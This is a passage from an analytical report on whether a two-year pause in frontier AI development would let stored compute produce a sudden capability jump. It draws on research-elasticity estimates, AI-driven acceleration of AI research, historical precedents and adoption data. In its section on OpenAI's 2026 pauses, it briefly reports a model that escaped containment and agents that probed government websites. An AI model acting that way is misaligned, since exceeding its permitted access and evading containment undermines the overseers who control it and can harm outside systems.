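| 0 | no change | no change |

For a two-year pause, a wide range of elasticities gives similar answers. The extra compute becomes nearly useless for research only if σ is close to zero. Parrack assumes that a US company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is similar to the middle of the table. Those figures imply a research elasticity of about one half, the value Gan uses.

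In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, because some of the companies are young. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

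In their first version, the inputs to research are simply labor and compute. If *K* is research compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage and *r* the price of compute, then

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

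The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. Training runs grew so fast that the cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute got cheaper. Yet companies shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if researchers could not do without these experiments. This version's estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

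The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they applied that ratio, one to three, to every company and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor mild complements.

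Under the second version, a company that used ten times as much compute for research after a pause, and also made its largest training run ten times as big, could do no more near-frontier experiments than before. To do more, it would have to increase the size of its largest run less than tenfold.

### Forethought's case against a hard compute limit

Debates about substitution usually concern the reverse case, in which AI supplies enormous amounts of research labor while compute stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one, software improvements alone can set off runaway acceleration only if each improvement makes the next easier to find. They consider this condition fairly implausible, because it would make progress run away even with a fixed number of human researchers.

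A few months before their paper, Tom Davidson argued against a hard compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists mostly estimate how well labor substitutes for capital in industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of the two varies perhaps twofold. An explosion in AI labor would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and the added workers would also be smarter and faster. Better algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

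Davidson also answers the near-frontier version of this argument. He suggests that researchers might learn enough from much smaller runs. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If such experiments had been essential, he argues, progress in methods should have slowed. This is a good point, but Gundlach and colleagues' finding weakens it. If much of the measured progress came from using a few methods at ever larger scale, it could have continued without many large experiments.

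Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would limit progress only in the late stages of an acceleration. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more skeptical. With compute accounting for about two thirds of how strongly research output responds to its inputs, it finds returns to AI labor too low for a runaway acceleration. It proposes testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A more recent theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doesn't resolve the question because its model leaves out the compute bottleneck.

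### How much AI already speeds up research

AI labor was already in use by late 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reads the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as claiming that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

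METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against a hard limit, but outsiders can't check it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result:

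1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Methods depend on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the boost to labor might need to be about tenfold to keep the same pace.

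Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. This is close to the calculated figure, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and the staff's reports are subjective.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, divides the credit differently. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers became more productive would also want to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

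labor^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, and AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to about 44%. Stored chips would then be more valuable after a pause, because the recent speed-up would have depended heavily on extra research compute.

### Faster steps or more of them at once

These estimates measure the overall speed of progress and do not show whether AI shortens each step of the work or helps companies do more steps at once. A smaller METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is more specific. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

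Better AI therefore sped up this work 1.8 times compared with somewhat older AI. The study was only a pilot, and it counted hours of human work, which can differ from computer running time. But the task points to one way AI can shorten running time too, which is by finding faster code, so that every later run takes less time.

Otherwise, the waiting limits the benefit. If a share *s* of a project's duration goes to steps that AI can't shorten, and AI makes the rest *u* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

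1 / (s + (1 − s)/u)

If half of a project's time is waiting, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and no speedup of the rest can more than double the project's speed. In the slow schedule for a tenfold overhang, training and post-training take 25 of the 50 weeks, and a fixed waiting period takes 13. If AI did the remaining 12 weeks of work ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 39 weeks.

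AI would do more to increase the amount of work done in parallel. If capacity to run AI agents kept growing at its recent pace, a developer could run about 21 times as many copies of the same model after two years. Trammell points out that the copies help only if they can divide up the work without repeating it and then combine their results. AIs doing research can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so he expects automation to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

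During a pause, companies could work on software for coordinating teams of AI agents, since this doesn't require a stronger model. Unless the rules forbid such work, a developer might resume research with enough chips to run thousands more AI researchers and a tested way to organize them.

AI could also make large training runs less important. A company that improves its AI mainly through reinforcement learning on an existing model, or through better software around it, can skip the longest step in the table, so the ten-week minimum would no longer apply. Each round of training and testing would still take time.

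### Which bottlenecks a pause would change

A pause would do most to relieve shortages of chips, power and buildings. Construction crews could finish data centers that companies had already ordered, and power companies could connect them. A developer that lacked the hardware for a training run ten times larger in January 2027 might have it by January 2029. Companies would also keep preparing training text and tasks if the rules allowed it.

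The time a large training run takes would still limit progress after a pause, although faster chips and more efficient methods could shorten it. After the run, a company would still need to do post-training, test the result, and collect data that only the new model can provide, which it could not do before training the model, however much compute it had stored.

A pause would probably worsen shortages of experienced people. AI Impacts notes that progress helps keep researchers from quitting, and a long halt would give them less reason to stay. Engineers who spent two years running old models for customers would still know how to keep large data centers working, but they would be out of practice at training one model across hundreds of thousands of chips. AI agents could replace some of the lost labor and search old code and logs for solutions, but they would help less with problems that nobody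 had met before.

The rules of the pause would affect how much practice people lost. If companies could keep training models up to the old maximum size, their teams and tools would stay ready, and they could resume larger runs sooner. A complete ban would make the first runs after the pause slower and less reliable, but it would also leave developers less prepared to handle the strongest models.

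## Past pauses and restarts, in AI and in other technologies

No government has stopped all work on the strongest AI models and then allowed it again, so the evidence on what happens when a pause ends is indirect. It comes from short pauses at one company, developers that started far behind and bought large amounts of compute, and other technologies whose progress stopped for outside reasons.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

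OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a security incident in July that affected another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

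GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, as reported by Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

The second pause followed another security incident, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates to September 20. This time OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An Associated Press story, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reports that OpenAI made the decision a few hours after a separate disclosure on September 25. Training resumed on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the halt lasted between six and eleven days.

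OpenAI released its next flagship model 47 days after that restart. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Very little can build up in two weeks, so that improvement should not be read as catch-up growth. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, which adds about 5.5% in two weeks. Using Whitfill and colleagues' estimated exponent, that much extra compute would lengthen a model's time horizon by about 2.4%, which is far too little to measure. Outsiders also can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's release date whether OpenAI caught up after the second pause. The model came out on its original date if OpenAI caught up fully, and only about a week late if it did not catch up at all. Outsiders don't know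 the original date, and release dates move by more than a week for many other reasons.

OpenAI's chips were not idle either. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety during the first pause. OpenAI's account of the second pause, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, lists among its improvements tests in which the company spent large amounts of compute having its strongest models attack its defenses. Between the two pauses, OpenAI was short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

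### xAI's late start

A better test of catch-up speed is a company that starts years late, buys many chips and uses methods others have already published. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the clearest case. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

In July 2024, Musk announced that training had begun on Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. The company says it built the cluster in 122 days. Grok 3, which was trained on Colossus, came out in February 2025. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

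The table compares xAI's releases and two of DeepSeek's with earlier OpenAI models of roughly the same ability. Except for Grok 3's ranking, the comparisons use test results that xAI and DeepSeek published themselves.

| Model | Release | Roughly comparable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok-1 | November 2023 | GPT-3.5, as used in ChatGPT in November 2022 | 12 months |
| xAI's Grok-2 | August 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3 months |
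| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | the leading models of early 2025 | about none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, first previewed in September 2024 | 4 months |

xAI went from about a year behind to roughly level in the 15 months between Grok-1 and Grok 3. It therefore covered about 27 months of the leaders' progress in 15, or 1.8 times the ordinary speed. That is clearly catch-up growth, but it is nothing like a jump overnight. Thirty weeks passed between the start of training on Colossus and the release of Grok 3, which is within the range of 9.5 to 50 weeks estimated above for turning a tenfold overhang into a finished model.

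xAI also seems to have paid heavily for its lack of experience. It said that Grok 3 used ten times the compute of earlier leading models, yet the result was only slightly better than its rivals. With equally good methods, ten times the compute should have multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The tenfold figure comes from xAI's own publicity, so this comparison is rough, but it fits Stein-Perlman's suspicion that a very large run goes worse for a company that has skipped the runs before it.

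After a general pause, developers could move faster than xAI did because they would already have teams, code and strong models, all of which xAI had to assemble from nothing. They could also move more slowly, because they would have nobody ahead of them to copy and would all want the same new chips at once. xAI could read how other developers had trained their models, hire people who had recently done it, and aim for abilities it knew were possible. Its record is therefore better evidence of how fast a company can assemble hardware and train a large model than of how fast it can go beyond what others have already done.

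### Chinese developers and the chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made slower to comply with the 2022 rules and which the 2023 rules banned.

Chinese developers nonetheless stayed fairly close. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies had made every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index.

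The controls restrict chips but leave research free. This is almost the reverse of the pause in the overhang claim, where a ban on AI research would let chips accumulate. The Chinese case suggests that a developer with good methods and too little compute can get nearly to the frontier, but not past it. A developer trying to match a level others have already reached gets help from published papers and sometimes from the leader's own models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

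A gap that stays around seven months also means that Chinese developers have progressed about as fast as the leaders. Copying kept them from falling further behind, but it did not let them catch up as xAI did. An obvious possible reason is that they had less compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on chips was.

If so, a sudden end to the controls would be one of the best available tests of the overhang claim. Chinese companies would have capable researchers, methods refined under a shortage, and suddenly much more compute. The US government has instead changed the rules piece by piece. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December 2025, President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. These piecemeal changes provide no clear starting date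 from which to measure a jump. Even a sudden end to the controls would show only how fast a follower can close a gap of several months while it can still observe the leader.

### Heninger's search for precedents

In a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Heninger looked for overhang outside AI in two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record how a technology's average cost and the quantity produced changed over time. AI Impacts' own collection has 21 case studies, most of which follow record performance. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

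He first looked for clear upward trends that stopped, then resumed much faster and returned to the old line. He checked the history of each one and counted it as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the stop, and if better inputs had driven the fast growth afterward. By "input" he meant something the technology depends on heavily, as AI depends on chips and vehicles on engines. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

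Only one pause had an outside cause and was followed by faster growth, and Heninger does not consider it a good example. Many other graphs show pauses followed by growth at the old rate or a slower one. Jumps in progress were uncommon, and they came more often after progress had been speeding up than after it had stalled.

This is evidence that catch-up growth is unusual, but it is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest. A graph can test the overhang claim only if something outside the technology stopped progress while its inputs kept improving, and Heninger does not count how many graphs met that condition. One case of catch-up among 50 such graphs would be strong evidence against overhang, but one among three would be little evidence either way. Many of the series also had no clear trend, so they could not have shown a return to trend.

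### From piston engines to jet cars

The closest case Heninger found was the land speed record, the fastest average speed of any vehicle over a measured kilometer or mile. The record had risen steadily between the wars. In August 1939, the British driver John Cobb reached 369.7 miles per hour, but then industry turned to other work during the Second World War. Cobb raised the record to 394.2 miles per hour in 1947, in the same car, and it hardly changed after that until 1963.

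Engines improved greatly in the meantime. Engineers developed the jet engine for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963, the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 miles per hour, the first time a jet car had beaten the record. He and his rivals then raised the record repeatedly, and by November 1965 Breedlove held it at 600.6. The record rose by 193 miles per hour in little more than two years, compared with 38 in the previous 24 years.

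This episode has all the parts of an overhang. An outside event stopped progress, the main input kept improving for other customers, and the record rose sharply once drivers could use the improved version. But the record did not return to its earlier trend. At the 1927 to 1939 pace, it would have reached about 720 miles per hour by late 1965. The jet cars made up about two thirds of the lost ground, and then another long pause followed.

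The jump also came later than people expect for AI, 18 years after the war ended in 1945. Heninger notes that the record had little strategic or economic value and that even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody would probably have built a jet car sooner, and progress would have been smoother. Leading AI companies would be unlikely to leave a better input unused for years. An abrupt end to an AI pause might therefore produce a faster response than the land speed record did, though the interruption would be much shorter.

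### Why optical fiber and particle accelerators do not count

The graph that best matches the predicted shape shows how much data an optical fiber can carry and how far. Progress stops, then jumps back to its earlier trend, but the cause was technical. Most generations of fiber needed one major design change. The fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain.

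Particle accelerators have a similar history. Physicists improved one design until the gains became small, then switched to another and made fast progress again. The accelerators' records form three such waves, beginning around 1930, 1945 and 1970.

Heninger excludes both because no outside event held them back, which is reasonable in a search for precedents for a government ban. But the fiber case suggests one way a jump could happen. If researchers under a cap on large runs developed several methods that worked well only in combination and at full scale, the gains might all arrive with the first large model after the cap ended. Fiber is evidence that such jumps sometimes happen, but not that a pause makes them more likely.

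### Naval building after the Washington treaty

Heninger asked readers for other examples, and the best candidate they offered was naval building between the world wars. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which largely stopped battleship construction and limited the size of new battleships. A later treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. By one count, the American fleet's total tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, from about 2.0 million to 11.3 million.

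The argument for calling this an overhang rests on aircraft carriers. While the treaties restricted fleets, several countries kept improving aircraft, with stronger engines, better airframes and new ways of attacking ships. When the United States began building at full speed, it built only ten battleships but well over a hundred carriers, most of them small escort carriers. If each escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the new ships amounted to about eight times the carrier force the country had when it entered the war. On this view, Japan's planners faced a much larger fleet than they had prepared for, and the suddenness of the increase changed the outcome.

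Heninger examined tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They combine warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserve ships, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no available data set for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

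Better figures would not settle the matter, because tonnage mostly measures how much a country spends on its navy. The United States built carriers because it was at war. Without the treaties and the war, it very likely would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945. The supporter of the carrier argument replied that the rate of increase mattered, regardless of its cause. That makes the case an example of mobilization. A government that feared losing an AI race might also spend heavily when a pause ended, but the resulting jump would come from the race rather than from anything that had built up during the pause.

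The treaties capped each country's total carrier tonnage but did not stop carrier construction, and the United States completed several carriers while they were in force. The fastest growth therefore came in a type of ship that had never been fully paused. The timing also fits poorly with a jump caused by the end of the limits. They expired at the end of 1936, but Congress did not approve the largest expansion until July 1940, after the fall of France.

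A fairer test would compare individual battleships before and after the halt. The American battleship *West Virginia*, completed in 1923, could make 21 knots. The *North Carolina*, similar in size and completed in 1941, could make about 28. Some of that gain came from better engines and boilers that became available during the halt. Without a reliable trend for battleship speeds before 1922, nobody can tell whether the gain was catch-up growth or ordinary progress that arrived late.

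The naval case is more useful as a guide to behavior under a cap. American designers found ways to get more from a ship of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty. A cap on training compute would reward the same kinds of behavior, and anything developers learned about using compute more efficiently would still be useful when the cap ended.

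### How bans usually end

The overhang claim's third premise is that a pause ends abruptly. Heninger suggests, as one of several speculative explanations for the lack of precedents, that bans rarely end abruptly because governments find it easier to pass a rule than to repeal one. The people who won a temporary ban are still organized when it is due to expire, and by then they are defending the status quo. The opposing industry has probably lost money and influence. Few laws carry an expiry date, and even parties that win elections on a promise to repeal a law often fail to do it.

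Heninger's main example is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to voluntarily halt two kinds of these experiments that it considered especially risky. Heninger incorrectly describes this as a ban on all such experiments. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced the halt with strict safety rules, but still ruled out some experiments. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules, but the field remains more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.

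The field advanced quickly afterward, and by 1978 researchers had produced human insulin in bacteria. There is no sign that the seven-month halt sped this up, and very little untapped progress could have built up in so short a time. The case does show that a pause can end in steps, with new rules in place, without crippling the research.

Prohibition in the United States ended much more suddenly. The federal ban on alcohol began in 1920 and ended on a single day in December 1933. Manufacturing had improved greatly during the ban and other countries had kept producing alcohol, so brewers and distillers might have restarted with much better methods. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban, so he relies on estimates of alcohol consumption from the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel. They estimate that consumption was lower just after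 Prohibition than before it.

That is weak evidence against overhang, because drinking depends on income, taste and law as well as the cost of production, and the ban ended during the Great Depression. It is better evidence about how bans end, since many states kept their own restrictions after the federal ban was lifted, and Mississippi stayed dry until 1966.

OpenAI's restarts in 2026 also fit Heninger's pattern. After the July incident, the company reviewed each kind of research separately before letting it resume, and it moved safety work to the new secure systems first. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, and this monitoring continued after the pause ended. After the second halt, the company barred training runs from the internet. It also told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again. A company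 that resumes under such conditions has less compute available for a jump than its stock of chips suggests.

Unlike domestic safety rules, some agreements between rivals have been followed by a rapid resumption. Britain began building two battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the naval limits expired. The moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 ended even more abruptly. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within a day or so. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest man-made explosion ever. According to the Arms Control Association, the world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958, the last year before the halt.

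Weapons laboratories kept designing during those three years, so they had new devices waiting to be tested. This looks more like an overhang than the naval case does, although the objection about motive also applies here. The Berlin crisis was under way, and both sides might have tested heavily in 1961 and 1962 even if there had been no moratorium. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much the weapons improved.

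A domestic pause on AI would probably end slowly, with licensing or testing rules left in place. A pause by international agreement could end within days if one country withdrew, giving the others a strong reason to move as fast as they could. When the ban on building battleships ended, construction began abruptly, but no new ship was ready for almost four years. Britain began two on New Year's Day 1937, and the first of them, *King George V*, entered service in December 1940. Training a model takes far less time than building a battleship, but it would still take time after a ban ended abruptly.

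### Whether chips make AI a special case

People who expect an overhang can reply that few of the technologies in Heninger's graphs depend on an input like computer chips. Manufacturers make chips for many uses, and the same money buys far more computing power every few years. The price of steel has never fallen nearly that fast, so a pause in bridge building would create very little overhang.

The reply works well against one of Heninger's comparisons, nuclear power. US nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power argue that looser rules could cut today's costs tenfold, to about their 1960s level. Nobody argues that costs would fall by a factor of a million, as they would if the industry returned to the early-1960s trend line. Heninger takes this as a sign that people don't expect overhang in other fields.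 But a reactor consists mostly of steel, concrete and skilled labor, which have not become exponentially cheaper, so nuclear power is a poor comparison for stored compute. It is a reasonable one for lost experience, since much of the early fall in costs probably came from practice, which stops when construction does.

Part of AI's history supports the reply. Researchers had worked out the main ideas behind modern image recognition by the end of the 1980s, but for two decades most of the field preferred other methods. Meanwhile, chipmakers kept improving graphics processors for video games. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards and entered it in the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. It made errors on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. The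 year before, the winning error rate had fallen by only two or three percentage points.

Here, chips made for other customers became cheap enough to transform a neglected technology, much as the jet engine transformed the land speed record. No ban had held neural networks back, so the case falls outside Heninger's definition. The three researchers also relied on several newer training techniques and on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, which had existed only since 2009. Still, it is a clear example of AI capabilities rising abruptly when researchers first applied existing hardware to mostly old ideas.

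Whether the same could happen after a pause depends on who else would be buying the chips. Carmakers bought essentially none of the jet engines, and neural networks made up essentially none of the demand for graphics processors in 2012. Heninger notes that AI is now one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialized AI chips, so a pause would reduce demand for these chips unless demand for existing models made up the difference. If a pause also shut down AI services, AI would be much more like Heninger's other technologies.

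The special nature of chips does not affect Heninger's points about people and money. An emerging technology attracts both partly because people expect it to do more later, and a ban weakens that expectation even if the government calls the ban temporary. Investors can return within months of a ban ending, but researchers who have changed careers and students who chose another field take longer to replace. AI companies' large revenues from existing products would now make them less vulnerable to this than the startups Heninger had in mind, but they still rely on investors to pay for their largest data centers.

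## Whether deployment would slow the effects

A developer that finished a much stronger model ten weeks after a pause ended would still need people to use it. If firms and governments take years to adopt new technology, a sudden jump in capabilities may not have equally sudden effects.

### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in a 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity. They restated it later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it.

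*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages, which Narayanan's slides illustrate with examples. The first is a new method, such as language models. The second is a product built on that method, such as an AI code editor. The third is early adoption, such as individuals using the editor to make simple apps. The last is adaptation, when organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

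Different things slow each stage. Companies have to turn an impressive but unreliable model into a dependable product, and users have to learn what it is good for. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

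Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, because a better model does not remove the legal and organizational obstacles to using it. If they are right, the same obstacles would slow the effects of a jump in capabilities after a pause.

Radiology so far fits the view that deployment slows AI's effects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it.

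### How widely people use AI

In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Fewer use AI almost every day, but the share using it at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first, the question covered only the production of goods and services. The share answering yes to that version rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

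The bureau then widened the question to include any business function, so the older and newer figures are not comparable. Under the new wording, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%. If the overall share kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach half by about the end of 2029.

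Even that would not mean AI had changed how they worked, since a business that uses a chatbot once in two weeks counts as a user. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported no effect on total employment in the previous six months.

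These answers about effects date from early 2026 or before, so they are weak evidence about the stronger agents released since. They also come from organizations, and people who can adopt AI without permission sometimes move much faster. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may reflect greater openness about using AI, but mathematicians can start using a new model the day it comes out.

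### Learning to use existing models

Adoption lags behind capability, so existing models can do much more than people use them for. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think.

Better software around a model can also make it more useful. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 impressed people mainly because the company had improved its *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. He calls the unused potential of existing models a "capability overhang", and thinks slower model development would both shrink it and benefit the leading companies commercially.

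Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, spoke to Reed of a "product overhang". He thinks people would keep getting better at using existing models even if training stopped for ten years, though he accepts that stronger models would do more, and probably more cheaply.

However, the same learning would make the next model easier to adopt. After two years of building AI into their work, many companies would have connected it to their databases, settled the contracts and trained their staff. They could replace the old model without repeating most of that work. Microsoft already plans for this, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that the company's harness can switch between models from several developers. With GPT-5, OpenAI made the change for ChatGPT users, who did not have to choose it themselves.

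Today's adoption figures probably overstate how long a new model would take to spread after a pause, because they mostly measure organizations adopting AI for the first time, which takes longer than upgrading. Organizations with two years of experience might be better at limiting what agents can do and noticing their mistakes, if the new model failed in familiar ways. A pause would do much less to speed up changes that require new laws or institutions.

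### Use inside the developer

An AI company's engineers can start giving a new model work as soon as it is good enough, often before release. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents by what that use would cost an outside customer. Their use has recently doubled about every month, while the share of US businesses using AI took about 11 months to rise by seven percentage points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures how much the researchers use agents and the other how many businesses use AI at all, but they show how different adoption can look inside a developer.

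AI research is the most important internal use because it can bring the next model sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that such AI would still face external limits on its power. METR's assessment suggests that by October 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic but had not fully automated it. That month, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that frontier models could not yet automate AI research on Epoch AI's new test.

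If internal use speeds up research after a pause, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection than it seems to. A hospital might spend three years introducing the first new model while the model's developer used it to build several more. The hospital's patients would be safe from a hasty introduction, but regulators would have to deal with the later models much sooner.

### How many copies stored chips could run

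Chips that accumulated during a pause would let a developer put more copies of a new model to work at once.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied this by the number of agents each chip could run. The chips could support 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5, or about 1.9 billion of the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

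One developer would have only part of that supply. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The new model has ten times the effective compute of the best model of January 2027, and a copy takes as much computing power to run as a copy of Fable 5.
- Without a pause, the model comes out in mid-June 2027, because a tenfold gain is worth about five and a half months of progress at the late-2026 pace.
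- With a two-year pause from January 2027, it comes out in mid-March 2029, about ten weeks after the restart.
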